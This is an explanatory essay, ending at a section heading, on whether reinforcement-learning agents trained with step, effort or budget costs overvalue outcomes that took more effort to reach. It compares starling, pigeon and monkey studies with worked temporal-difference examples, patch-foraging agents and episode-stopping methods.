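# Do reinforcement-learning agents trained under step and compute costs overvalue what they paid more to reach?

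## The prediction, and what would count as overvaluation

History-dependent valuation means valuing an option differently depending on how one reached it, even when its future losses and gains are the same. Biologists have reported it in several animals, and some of the causes they propose might also operate in artificial agents, computer programs that learn by trial and error to collect reward. Trainers often penalize these programs for effort, measured in steps, movements or pieces of text. The question is whether an agent trained this way comes to overvalue what it incurred larger penalties to reach.

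The model case is an experiment with European starlings, which *Cost can increase preference in starlings* (Kacelnik and Marsh, 2002) reports. In some training trials, a starling had to make 16 one-metre flights before it could peck a key of one colour. In others, it had to make only four before it could peck a key of another colour. Both keys gave the same food, and the birds saw only one key at a time. When the birds were later offered both colours with no flights required, most preferred the colour that had followed the harder work, even though neither key now offered a better outcome. *Animals Prefer Reinforcement that Follows Greater Effort* (Zentall, 2013) gives the proportion as 83%.

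Similar effects have been reported in other species. Zentall describes pigeons that pecked a white key once to bring up one colour and 20 times to bring up another, with both colours leading to food. The pigeons later showed a 69.3% preference for the 20-peck colour. In the same review, mice came to prefer a food they had at first liked less after the number of lever presses needed to get it rose from one to 15. Lydall, Gilmour and Dwyer (2010), in *Rats place greater value on rewards produced by high effort*, found the effect with sucrose, and *Greater effort increases perceived value in an invertebrate* (2018) extends the claim to ants. The pigeon result is uncertain, though. Vasconcelos and Urcuioli (2009), in *Extensive Training is Insufficient to Produce the Work-Ethic Effect in Pigeons*, gave pigeons at least 60 extra training sessions and found no significant preference in either of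 two experiments, one of which used a procedure close to that of the starling study.

The kind of cost also seems to matter. *Testing cognitive models of decision-making* (Kacelnik, Vasconcelos and Monteiro, 2022) reviews later work in which starlings preferred the option that had required more flying, but were indifferent when it had only required more waiting. This makes the result harder to apply to machines, because the most common cost in artificial training is time.

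Kacelnik and colleagues also note that the birds prefer the reward that hard work used to bring when they can get it without work, but do not choose to work harder. The prediction for artificial agents is therefore about options with the same forward value, not a general preference for effort. Forward value is the expected sum of rewards minus costs from now on, excluding costs already incurred. Offered two such options, an agent trained under effort costs should more often pick the one that used to take it more effort to reach.

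### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent is whatever selects the actions, such as a program steering a robot or a language model writing text. At each time step the agent is in some state, which is a description of its situation. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and moves to a new state. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. The trainer decides what earns reward, and the learning procedure adjusts the policy to increase the reward, whether or not the agent feels anything about it.

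The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment onward:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward eight steps away is multiplied by 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. The value function V gives the return the agent can expect from each state if it follows its policy. Past rewards and costs do not appear in the sum.

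Agents have to estimate V from experience, and a common method is temporal-difference learning. La Camera and Richmond (2008), in *Modeling the Violation of Reward Maximization and Invariance in Reinforcement Schedules*, set it out in a form that needs two lines. After a move from state s to state s′ with reward r, the agent computes a discrepancy δ and corrects its old estimate by a fraction α of it:

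δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The target for the correction contains V(s′), which is itself an estimate. Bootstrapping means updating one estimate from another instead of waiting for the full return. It is quick, but it lets an error in one state's value spread to the values of the states that lead to it.

The theory behind these formulas assumes that the state has the Markov property, meaning that what happens next depends only on the present state. In *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026) write that "the current state is all you need to know an action's possible effects." Real agents often can't observe the full state, so they may treat different states as the same, which is called state aliasing. For example, a robot whose camera can't distinguish two corridors will hold one value estimate for both. An agent that sees its whole situation has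 no reason to value an option by the steps or compute it took to reach, because the option's value depends only on what follows. A bias would therefore have to come from something else, and state aliasing is one candidate.

Training can penalize an agent's effort in several ways. A step penalty is a fixed negative reward at every time step. The total penalty grows linearly, so eight steps lose exactly four times as much reward as two. An action cost depends on what the agent does. For example, a simulated robot may lose reward for the force its joints apply but lose none for standing still. A token cost is the equivalent for a language model, which loses a little reward for each token, or short piece of text, that it writes.

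A limited budget, by contrast, is a stock of steps, energy or tokens that ends or restricts the episode (a single run of the task) when the agent has used it up. Drawing on the stock may not reduce the agent's reward until the stock is nearly gone, and then the agent can lose all of it. Under a budget, but not under a plain step penalty, the value of a reward can depend on how much the agent has left, much as food is worth more to an animal with low energy reserves.

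### The two-corridor test

A small example makes the prediction exact. An agent learns about two corridors, a long one that takes 8 steps and ends at a red door, and a short one that takes 2 steps and ends at a blue door. The step cost is 0.1, and reaching either door gives a reward of 1. To keep the sums simple, γ is 1. The figures that follow are derived from these definitions, whereas the starling figures above were measured.

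Walking the long corridor from its start yields a return of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and walking the short one yields 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Temporal-difference learning reaches these values by working backward from the doors. One step before the red door, the value settles at −0.1 + 1 = 0.9. Two steps before it, the value is −0.1 + 0.9 = 0.8, and so on back to 0.2 at the entrance. The value one step before the short corridor's door is also 0.9, because a state's value includes only the step penalties still to come.

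Training places the agent in one corridor at a time, equally often in each. If the agent could choose, it would soon walk only the short corridor and rarely reach the red door, so a later preference for blue might reflect only poor knowledge of red. The starling experiments used single-key trials for the same reason. In the test, the agent stands in a new room with both doors one step away. Opening either door is worth 0.9. If the agent's valuation depends on its history in the predicted direction, it will prefer red.

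We can learn very little about the strength of a preference from a single agent. Many trained policies always take the action with the highest estimate, so an agent that estimates 0.9001 for red and 0.9000 for blue will open the red door every time, and a negligible difference will look like a strong preference. Experimenters can instead train many agents, swap the colours for half of them, as the pigeon studies did with their keys, and test whether the agents prefer whichever colour was paired with the long corridor.

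Another drawback of an exact tie is that the agent loses nothing by choosing red, since overvaluation does harm only when the favoured option is worse. *State-dependent learning and suboptimal choice* (Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2005) reports a second starling experiment that suggests how to measure overvaluation. It varied hunger, where the earlier study had varied work. The birds learned one option while hungry and another after feeding. When both options delivered food after 10 seconds, the birds strongly preferred the one they had learned while hungry. They became indifferent when that option's delay rose to 17.5 seconds, so the extra 7.5 seconds measures the size of the bias.

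The same can be done with doors by moving the red one back one step at a time until half the agents choose it. If that takes three extra steps, at 0.1 per step, the agents overvalue red by 0.3. An agent that still prefers red at two extra steps gives up 0.2 each time it chooses red.

The preference could also be reversed. Suppose an agent valued each door at the total return of the episodes in which it had met that door. Red would be valued at 0.2 and blue at 0.8, so the agent would choose blue in the test. This valuation is also history-dependent, since the doors are worth the same from where the agent stands, but it undervalues the costly outcome, the reverse of what the starlings showed. It also seems an easier mistake for a learning system to make. A proposed mechanism therefore has to explain the direction of the error, not just why the past affects the estimates.

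### Preferring the outcome and refusing to quit

People who talk about sunk costs in machines often confuse two claims. The starlings' preference concerned finished outcomes, since the birds had already done the work and eaten when they later rated the signals differently. Sunk-cost persistence happens in the middle of a task, when an agent is less willing to quit because of what it has already spent, even though the forward value is the same.

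The corridors can show both. Suppose an agent has walked 6 steps into the long corridor, has 2 steps to go, and can take an exit with a reward of 0.85. Continuing is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so it should leave. An agent that starts at the same spot has incurred no step costs, but continuing is also worth 0.8 to it, so it should leave too. Sunk-cost persistence means that the agent that walked the 6 steps takes the exit less often than the one that started there.

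An agent's growing reluctance to quit is not by itself evidence of overvaluation. Suppose an exit is worth 0.5. At the entrance, continuing is worth only 0.2, so the agent should leave. Six steps later, continuing is worth 0.8, so it should stay. An agent that would have left at the entrance but refuses to leave near the door is comparing its options correctly, because most of the cost is behind it and the whole reward is still to come.

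Experiments with animals have measured persistence separately. Zentall (2016), in *When Humans and Other Animals Behave Irrationally*, describes pigeons that could earn food by pecking one colour 30 times or another colour 10 times. Once the birds had started on the 30-peck colour, they preferred to finish it, even after only 5 pecks, when finishing took 25 more pecks and switching took 10. In a related test, where the choice was between 30 pecks and 15 with no work already done, the birds preferred the 15-peck colour.

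La Camera and Richmond found a subtler example in monkeys. The monkeys worked through series of identical trials, with a cue showing their progress and a drop of liquid at the end of each series. In the next-to-last trial, 20 of 24 monkeys made fewer errors the longer the series had been, although the distance to the reward was the same. Ordinary temporal-difference learning assigns those trials equal value. The monkeys never chose between two outcomes, so the result bears on persistence but doesn't show what they would have preferred afterwards.

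Fujimaki and Sakagami (2016), in *Experience that Much Work Produces Many Reinforcers Makes the Sunk Cost Fallacy*, propose three conditions for calling persistence a fallacy. The past investment must cause the persistence, continuing must bring a worse result than stopping, and some signal must make it clear that continuing is a mistake. They apply the last condition to an earlier experiment by Navarro and Fantino, in which pigeons pecked for food. On half the trials food came after 10 pecks, and on the rest it took 40, 80 or 160. After 10 pecks without food, a pigeon needed 70 more on average to finish the trial but only 45 to complete a new one, so it did better to start again.

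All the pigeons started again when the key changed colour after the tenth peck, but three of the four carried on when it did not. Losing count could explain their persistence as well as sunk cost could. If they lost count, the fifth and tenth pecks were, in reinforcement-learning terms, aliased states, meaning that the agent cannot tell them apart and so cannot quit at the right one.

Zentall suggests that one mechanism might cause both effects, since earlier effort could add value both to completing a task and to its product. That is possible, but we can't assume it holds for artificial agents, so evidence for one effect is weak evidence for the other. An agent could abandon a corridor exactly when it should and still favour red doors afterwards, or it could persist in every corridor it enters and then show no preference in the test room.

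### Preferences over states and over trajectories

Whether any of this is a mistake depends on what the agent's preferences are about. A utility function assigns a number to each thing an agent might get, and the agent chooses the one with the highest number, but the theory doesn't specify what kinds of things these are.

Suppose first that utility depends only on future states, such as which door the agent reaches, what reward it gets and how many steps remain. In the test room, both doors then have a utility of 0.9, provided colour itself is worth nothing, so a systematic preference for the door from the long corridor contradicts the function. Persistence contradicts it too, because an agent that walked 6 steps and an agent that started at the same spot have identical futures, and no function of the future alone can make staying better for one and going better for the other. Pompilio and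 Kacelnik compared their results from hungry and well-fed starlings with models of this kind, which they call path-independent.

The contradiction disappears if the utility function instead ranges over whole trajectories, including the past. Suppose an agent's utility is the forward value of a door plus 0.02 for every step it took in training to reach that door. The red door is then worth 0.9 + 0.16 = 1.06 and the blue door 0.9 + 0.04 = 0.94, so the agent is consistent in opening the red door. A bonus for finishing what the agent has started would make persistence consistent in the same way.

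Past costs can produce the effect only if they interact with the present choice, as they do through the bonus of 0.02 per step. Ordinary returns contain no such term. If utility is the plain sum of every reward and cost in the agent's life, the costs of the 8 steps and the 2 steps are already in the total whichever door the agent opens now, so they lower the value of both options equally and don't affect the choice.

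For any behaviour, there is a utility function over trajectories that the behaviour maximises, such as the one that assigns 1 to the trajectory the agent actually takes and 0 to every other. If we allow such functions without restriction, no agent ever overvalues anything, and the prediction is trivially true.

Restricting the utility function to states does not settle the matter by itself either. A single agent that opens red doors might have a utility function over states that happens to rate red above blue, which is another reason to swap the colours. A state can also include the agent's past. Harutyunyan and colleagues note that the complete history of an agent's observations always qualifies as a Markov state, and once the history counts as part of the state, a preference over states can be a preference over pasts.

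So the claim needs a fixed standard, and the obvious one in reinforcement learning is the trainer's reward function, applied from the moment of choice onward. By that standard, an agent that walks two extra steps to reach the red door has lost 0.2, even if some other utility function would justify the walk. The standard changes if the trainer changes the reward function. If the trainer adds a bonus of 0.3 for walking a corridor from entrance to door, an agent that started at the entrance and has two steps left would earn 1.1 by continuing, so it is right to refuse the exit at 0.85. An agent that started two steps from the door would earn only 0.8 by continuing, so it should take the exit.

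## What an agent that sees its whole situation should learn

A short derivation shows that an agent observing everything relevant to its future should have no preference between the red and blue doors, whatever penalties it incurred in the long corridor.

The Bellman equation gives the value of a state under the best possible policy. With a step penalty c, and in a world where each action has one predictable result, it is:

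V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) − c + γV(s′) ]

Here r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, before the penalty, and s′ is the next state. If an action can lead to several states, the last term becomes their average value, weighted by probability. The value of s depends on the next reward, the next penalty and the value of the next state, which in turn depends only on later rewards and penalties. Penalties incurred before reaching s therefore don't affect its value.

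It may seem to matter that trainers score agents on whole episodes, early penalties included. But after t steps, the return for the whole episode splits into two parts:

G₀ = (r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵗ⁻¹rₜ₋₁) + γᵗGₜ

Each r now has its penalty subtracted. The part in brackets is the same whatever the agent does next, and γᵗ is positive, so the action with the highest return from now on also gives the highest return for the episode.

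The argument holds only if the total cost is the sum of the step costs and the state is complete. If each step cost more as the agent walked farther, for example, the state would have to include the distance walked. Harutyunyan and colleagues point out that the Bellman equation treats whatever the state leaves out as noise, so an agent with incomplete observations learns an average over situations that may differ in value.

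### Values in the two corridors

Without discounting, a position n steps from either door is worth 1 − 0.1n, and each door is worth 1 on arrival. The table gives the values for the original step penalty, the same penalty with discounting, and a penalty twice as large. The row with two steps left gives the value at the short corridor's entrance.

| Steps left | Penalty 0.1, γ = 1 | Penalty 0.1, γ = 0.9 | Penalty 0.2, γ = 1 |
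|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (long entrance) | 0.2 | −0.09 | −0.6 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.12 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.2 |
| 2 (short entrance) | 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0 (either door) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

While the agent is still learning, it also values the two doors equally if it has visited them equally often. Suppose all estimates start at 0 and the learning rate α is 0.1. Temporal-difference learning then gives the position in front of either door a value of 0.59 after 10 visits and 0.90 after 50. The update does not depend on the steps taken to reach that position. If the agent had visited the red door only 10 times and the blue one 50 times, it would prefer blue, but this gap would come from unequal practice and would close as the agent practiced more with both doors.

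### Discounting, effort and visible budgets

Discounting with γ at 0.9 widens the gap in value between the two entrances from 0.6 to 0.8, but the value one step from either door is still 0.9. The long corridor's entrance is then worth slightly less than zero, so an agent that could stay outside at no cost would do so.

To model action costs, we replace the constant c with a cost c(a) that depends on the action. Suppose both corridors are four steps long, but one is steep and costs 0.2 per step while the other is level and costs 0.05. The entrances are again worth 0.2 and 0.8, and each door is worth 1. Unlike the starlings, which responded to past flying but not to past waiting, this agent treats effort and delay alike. It subtracts both along the way, so neither should affect its later choice.

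A limited budget needs one more change, because the agent's options now depend on its remaining stock b. The stock has to become part of the state:

V(s, b) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γV(s′, b − c(a)) ]

*Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (2019) derives an optimality equation for states that include a budget, and *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) similarly adds the remaining budget to the state. With language models, the trainer can tell the agent how much of the budget is left. The method in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) subtracts the cost of each turn and writes the new balance into the text the agent reads.

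Suppose an agent has a budget of 10 steps and no step penalty, and a second prize worth 0.5 lies four steps beyond each door. After the long corridor, the agent reaches the red door with 2 steps left, too few for the second prize, so its position is worth 1. After the short corridor, it reaches the blue door with 8 steps left, so its position is worth 1.5. The path affects these values only by changing how many steps remain, so reaching either door with 8 steps left would be worth 1.5.

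An experimenter who lets the remaining budget differ between the doors will therefore measure a real difference in forward value, and here it favours the door that was cheaper to reach. The fair test gives the agent the same stock at both doors, after training in which it has met each door with large and small stocks. (Hidden budgets are a different problem, since the agent can't make this adjustment.)

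Deadlines work the same way. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) argues that an agent with a time limit needs the remaining time in its state, and notes that elapsed time is enough if the limit never varies. So an agent can have a good reason to act on what it has spent when that shows how much is left.

### What penalties do change

Trainers use step penalties because they have large effects on behaviour, including how quickly an agent learns. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) describes a 1993 result by Koenig and Simmons about an agent whose estimates all start at zero. If only the goal gives a reward, the time needed to learn good behaviour can grow exponentially with the number of states, because the agent wanders at random until it finds the goal. With a penalty on each step, the number of steps it needs grows only with the number of actions times the square of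 the number of states.

Penalties also make agents hurry. When every step before the goal has the same negative reward, the policy that reaches the goal soonest has the highest return, as *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) shows by writing out the sum. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that physical robots learned from camera images with only a constant negative reward. Their policies could beat those trained with more elaborate rewards, even on measures designed for those rewards. *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (2026) uses a base penalty of −1 per step to get shorter proofs about security protocols.

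An agent can hurry too much. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Hao (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to reach past two pillars that it couldn't observe. With a step cost and a penalty only for collisions, the arm learned to pass within 9.6 mm of the pillars. Adding a penalty for being close to them widened the gap to 47.9 mm and made the path about 19% longer.

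When the cost is energy, there can be a best speed. Suppose a simulated pedestrian uses e_s units of energy per second to stand and a further e_w·v² to walk at speed v. Covering a distance d takes d/v seconds, so it uses (e_s/v + e_w·v)d units of energy. This is lowest when v = √(e_s/e_w), where it equals 2√(e_s·e_w)·d. *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this figure for a walk at the optimal speed. If the walk takes more energy than standing still until the episode ends, the best policy may be to stand still, unless the trainer adds a penalty for not finishing.

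Heavy step penalties can make it best to end the episode early. Suppose the corridors have an exit worth 0. The long corridor is worth 1 − 8c at its entrance, so an agent there should leave at once if the step penalty c exceeds 0.125. In the short corridor, it should leave only if the penalty exceeds 0.5. *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021) describes a small grid with one exit worth +1 and another worth −1. If the step penalty exceeds 1.6284, the best policy generally heads for the nearest exit, even if that exit is worth −1.

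Trained agents do this too. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) compared negative rewards with neutral ones in tasks where an episode could end in several ways. In one of these tasks, GoToDoor, agents with negative rewards had shorter episodes and succeeded less often. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) warns of the same bias wherever failure ends the episode. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves that an idealised agent whose rewards are all negative will seek immediate termination if it can, because termination counts as zero reward.

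If an agent can avoid penalties by doing nothing, it may learn to do nothing. *RLVP* (2026) calls this the "inaction trap" and reports that agents trained with a penalty but no reward for the outcome had zero success in every run.

These effects all come from penalties still ahead of the agent, so they are not history-dependent valuation. The larger those penalties are, the more reason the agent has to quit, whereas sunk-cost persistence would mean carrying on because of penalties already incurred.

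### Why agents quit less near the goal

An agent that would have taken an exit at the entrance can be right to refuse the same exit near the door. After k steps of the long corridor, the value of continuing is 1 − 0.1(8 − k), so an exit worth 0.5 stops being the better choice after three steps.

This looks even more like sunk-cost persistence when the agent's choices are partly random. Suppose the agent receives the offer once and chooses by the common softmax rule, which makes the better option more likely as the gap in value grows. If the rule's temperature, which sets the amount of randomness, is 0.1, the agent accepts 95% of offers at the entrance, 50% after three steps and 5% after six. Quitting falls steeply with the number of steps walked, even though the agent counts only the steps ahead.

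A single corridor can't separate the two explanations, since steps walked and steps left always add up to 8. Experimenters could add a corridor of 20 steps and make the offer when three steps remain in each. Continuing is worth 0.7 in both, but the agent has walked 5 steps in one and 17 in the other. An agent that sees its whole situation will accept equally often. La Camera and Richmond's monkeys faced a comparison of this kind, which is why their result is harder to explain by closeness to the reward. (Data on quitting also carry selection effects, because the agents still present late in a task may differ from those that left.)

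Gao's grid contains both rising values and behaviour that looks stubborn. With a step cost of 0.04, the values along the safe route to the good exit are 0.705, 0.762, 0.812, 0.868 and 0.918. Moves in this grid sometimes slip sideways. When the step cost is below 0.0221, the best action in the square beside the bad exit is to push against a wall until a slip carries the robot up or down. Each push works with probability 0.2, so the robot needs five pushes on average. After twenty failures it still needs five more on average, so pushing is still the best action, for the same reason as on the first push.

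### Agents that stay too long in a patch

Researchers have tested when deep reinforcement-learning agents, which use large neural networks to estimate values or choose actions, leave a source of reward that is running down. In this patch-foraging task, the agent has to decide when to travel to a fresh patch. According to Eric Charnov's 1976 marginal value theorem, an optimal agent leaves when the patch's reward rate falls below the average rate for the whole environment, including travel time. An agent that overvalued a patch because of the long journey there would stay past that point.

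Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, trained 12 agents in a simulated 3D world, a flat square 32 metres across with two patches. A step inside a fresh patch gave a reward of 1/30, and the reward shrank by about 1% with each further step there. When an agent entered one patch, the other recovered fully. Steps outside the patches gave no reward, so travel took time but carried no explicit penalty.

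The agents had access to most of the relevant information. A patch's colour showed its current reward, and each agent had a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, so it can register the length of a journey. The researchers trained three agents at each of four discount factors, with the patches between 5 and 12 metres apart, then tested every agent for 50 episodes at each of four distances.

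The agents left a patch after 121.7 steps on average and stayed 9.6 steps longer for each extra metre between patches. Longer stays are correct when travel takes longer, but the agents stayed an average of 15.8 steps beyond the undiscounted optimum.

Discounting explains most of the excess. An agent that leaves a patch earns nothing for a while and then reaches a richer one. The average journey took about 58 steps, and with γ at 0.99 a reward 58 steps away is worth 56% of its full value, so the agent has reason to take a little more from its current patch before leaving. Wispinski and colleagues simulated the choice to stay or leave using each agent's own discount factor. Measured against this simulation, the average excess fell to 0.9 steps, with a standard error of 2.8, so discounting accounts for about 94% of the original excess. The agents that discounted least also came closest to the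 undiscounted optimum.

The small average hides errors in both directions. Compared with the discounted optimum, the agents stayed too long when the patches were 6 or 8 metres apart, left too early at 12 metres, and showed no significant error at 10. An agent that overvalued what it had travelled far to reach should instead stay too long after the longest journeys. These agents seem more likely to have adjusted to distance, but not by enough.

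This is only weak evidence against history-dependent valuation, because the study didn't vary past and future travel separately. Once an agent was moving between patches, it had travelled as far to reach each patch as it would have to travel to reach the next. A better test would bring agents to identical patches by long and short routes, keep the distance to the next patch the same, and compare how long they stay.

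In *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025) ran a similar task in a two-dimensional game with patches 3, 5, 7 or 9 squares apart. They compared DreamerV2, which learns a model of its world and practises on imagined futures, with PPO and R2D2, which have no such model. DreamerV2 stayed close to the undiscounted optimum but overstayed slightly in at least three of the four layouts. Because it discounted future rewards by a factor of 0.995 per step, we should expect some overstaying even if past travel had no effect.

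PPO overstayed by far more, and R2D2 failed to learn the task. PPO's longest stays came in the layout where the optimum was shortest, so its errors don't look like a response to long journeys either. Fonseca and colleagues credit the world model for DreamerV2's success, but they didn't tune any of the algorithms, and the PPO agents wandered between patches. The agents in the earlier study came close to the optimum for their discount factors without a world model.

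### Episodes without a way to stop

*The Courage to Stop* (Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) argues that the sunk cost fallacy is inherent in current deep reinforcement-learning methods. However, it defines the fallacy as "the tendency towards continuing an episode until termination", which is different from persisting because of what has already been spent. In ordinary training, the agent chooses actions such as how hard to push a joint, and the episode runs until the task or the time limit ends it. The agent usually has no action for giving up and starting again, so we can't infer from its staying how it values what it has spent.

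Their remedy, LEAST (short for "learn to stop"), adds a rule for ending episodes. The rule uses Q-values, which estimate the return from taking a given action in a given state and following the policy afterwards. LEAST stores the Q-values from recent episodes. At the tenth step of a new episode, for example, it sets a threshold based on the median of the stored Q-values for that step, and sends the agent back to the start if the current Q-value is below the threshold.

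The threshold also depends on how much the agent might still learn. LEAST multiplies the median by a weight, the typical size of the learning signal at that step divided by its present size. In an unfamiliar situation the present signal is large, so the threshold drops and the agent carries on. In a familiar one the threshold rises. (When the median is negative, the rule inverts the weight to keep the same effect.)

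Liu and colleagues tested the rule in three mazes that had the same layout, with long dead ends, but increasingly long horizons. As the horizon grew, the scores of agents trained with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, fell to about 60 out of 100, while the scores of agents with LEAST fell only slightly. Each result was an average over five runs. The rule also improved several algorithms on simulated robots, although it sometimes made their scores more variable.

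These results show that cutting off poor episodes can make training more efficient. The agents had a million time steps for training, and they couldn't use the steps they spent in a familiar dead end to learn something new. But their reward didn't include a penalty for using up those steps. An agent that keeps moving in a dead end may be getting the best return still available in that episode, even though the trainer would rather start another.

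LEAST doesn't measure or correct for past spending either. Its rule compares Q-values, which estimate future value, with other such estimates at the same step number. To find sunk-cost persistence, experimenters would have to give the agents a stop action with a known payoff. They could then test whether an agent that had walked into a dead end stopped less often than one that had started there with the same time left.

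## Bootstrapping and state aliasing: how a path can alter the value of its end

An agent that sees its whole situation ends up valuing both doors equally. But if learning is incomplete or the agent sees less than it needs to, the learning procedure might still include the penalty for crossing a corridor in the estimated value of the door at its end. A single temporal-difference update shows why this doesn't normally happen.

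Call the position n steps from a door square n. Suppose every estimate starts at 0, γ is 1 and the learning rate α is 0.1. The agent steps from square 2 of the long corridor to square 1 and loses 0.1. The discrepancy is:

δ = −0.1 + V(square 1) − V(square 2) = −0.1 + 0 − 0 = −0.1

The estimate for square 2 therefore drops to −0.01. The calculation used the estimate for square 1 but didn't change it. When the agent then opens the red door, δ is −0.1 + 1 − 0 = 0.9, and the estimate for square 1 rises to 0.09.

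Each update corrects the value estimate for the state the agent has just left, using the state it has just entered. Information about rewards and penalties therefore travels from later states to earlier ones. The door's reward takes at least eight walks to reach the entrance of the long corridor, because it moves back one square per walk. The penalties on squares 8 to 2 change only the estimates for those squares, never the estimate for square 1.

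In a common variant called TD(λ), the agent keeps a fading trace of the states it has recently visited and uses each new discrepancy to correct all of them (Patterson, White and White, 2021, *A Generalized Projected Bellman Error for Off-policy Value Estimation in Reinforcement Learning*). This speeds up learning, but the corrections still go to earlier states.

*Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values* (2021) studies how often an agent starting in one state can expect to visit another, with later visits discounted. An agent can learn these visit counts with a backward version of the Bellman equation, which extends a path at its far end. The paper notes that this equation "has no analogue on V", the value function, so it gives no way to pass a corridor's cost forward to the value of its door.

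There are exceptions to the usual direction, but most of them lower the estimate for the red door instead of raising it.

### Starting estimates that haven't worn off

An estimate begins at some arbitrary number, and each visit removes only part of the error. If the target stays fixed at the true value v, then after n visits the estimate is:

V = v + (V₀ − v)(1 − α)ⁿ

V₀ is the starting estimate. The estimate for an outcome the agent has rarely visited keeps more of V₀. The figures below are calculated from this formula, not measured.

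An agent that has visited the red door 10 times and the blue door 50 times prefers blue if its estimates start at 0. The last square before each door is worth 0.9, but if the estimates start at 2, the agent values the one before the red door at 1.28 and the one before the blue door at 0.91, so it prefers red. Less practice with a door can therefore make the agent favor it or avoid it, depending on whether the initial estimates are too high or too low.

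A starting value of zero is too low for a door that gives a reward, but too high for one with a negative return. Suppose opening either door brings a net loss of 0.5. An agent that started from zero values red at −0.33 after 10 visits and blue at −0.50 after 50. It now prefers the door at the end of the long corridor, as the starlings did, but only because it has learned less about how bad that door is.

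This kind of error is most likely to last when the agent underrates the outcome that is harder to reach. An agent that underrates red may stop opening the red door, and then nothing corrects its estimate, whereas an agent that overrates red will keep opening the door and correct its estimate with each visit. Starting estimates can therefore produce a preference like the starlings' early in training, but they don't explain well why a preference would persist while the agent keeps choosing.

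Forcing the agent to train in one corridor at a time removes the problem only if it reaches both doors equally often. If it instead spends equal time in each corridor, say 1,000 steps, it reaches the red door 125 times and the blue door 500 times. At a learning rate of 0.01, its estimates are then 0.64 for the red door and 0.89 for the blue door.

### A rule that carries value forward

La Camera and Richmond changed the update rule to explain why monkeys made fewer errors in the next-to-last trial of a longer series. In each trial, a monkey held a bar, waited for a red dot to turn green and had to release the bar in time. A series had one, two or three trials, and some monkeys also did series of four. After an error, the monkey repeated the trial, so it kept its progress.

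The difference between the series was statistically significant in 12 of the 20 monkeys that showed it. It also depended on the cues. When the experimenters chose the cues at random, so that the cues no longer showed progress, 10 of the 15 monkeys tested made about the same proportion of errors in every trial. That proportion was about as low as in the final trials of the cued series, so the monkeys could do better in the early trials than they usually did.

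La Camera and Richmond proved that no temporal-difference rule, including TD(λ), can produce the effect if it uses only the remaining trials. The final trial is worth the reward r whatever the length of the series. The next-to-last trial's value depends only on the final trial's, so it can't depend on the length either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier trial.

Their own rule therefore also looks back one trial:

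δ = r + γV(next) + σV(previous) − V(current)

The parameter σ is the fraction of the previous trial's value that the current trial receives. For the first trial of a series, σ is 0. With γ = 0.4 and σ = 0.3, which gave the best fit for one of the monkeys, a series of two trials settles where:

V₁ = 0.4V₂ and V₂ = 1 + 0.3V₁

This gives V₂ = 1/0.88 = 1.136. The next-to-last trial is worth 0.455 in a series of two and 0.526 in a series of three, which matches the monkeys' greater care in the longer series. Under the ordinary rule, both would be worth 0.4.

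Under the rule, the final cue also gains value as the series gets longer. La Camera and Richmond propose letting monkeys choose between the final cues of a long and a short series, at equal cost and for the same reward. Their model predicts that the monkeys would prefer the cue from the longer series, which would match the starlings' preference.

They conclude that the model implies a preference based on the effort an animal has expended. However, the rule contains no effort. The trials in the model are free, and what moves forward is the value of the previous trial, which is positive because a reward is coming. If each unrewarded trial costs 1, the order reverses:

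| Trials in the series | Value of final cue, free trials | Value of final cue, unrewarded trials cost 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.136 | 0.795 |
| 3 | 1.158 | 0.645 |

With the cost, the first trial of a two-trial series is worth −0.68, and 30% of that value carries over to the final trial. The bonus for the two-trial series disappears when an unrewarded trial costs 0.4, because the first trial is then worth zero. So the rule predicts a preference for outcomes that follow a longer wait in a promising situation, but the opposite preference if the work becomes unpleasant enough to outweigh the prospect of reward.

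That doesn't fit the starlings' behavior well, because they showed no preference when they only had to wait, while the rule's bonus is largest when the steps on the way carry no penalty.

The prediction also depends on a difference in value between the series' final cues, but the monkeys performed equally well in the final trials of every series. La Camera and Richmond explain this by assuming that performance levels off when value is high, so the cues could differ in value without affecting the error rate. A choice test could show whether they do.

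For the corridors, with γ at 0.9, σ at 0.1 and a step penalty of 0.1, the same arithmetic gives a value of 0.986 for the last square before the red door and 0.978 for the last square before the blue door. The agent prefers red, but the bias is only 0.008, less than a tenth of one step's penalty. Above a penalty of about 0.30, the agent prefers blue. An artificial agent would have this bias only if its designers added the σ term, since the standard update doesn't include it.

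Even then, the bias has to come from training in separate corridors. If both doors follow directly from one decision point, the rule passes the same amount of value to each, so the difference between their values stays the same. La Camera and Richmond simulated such choices and found that σ had no effect on how often the model chose each option.

### Methods that adjust both ends of a step

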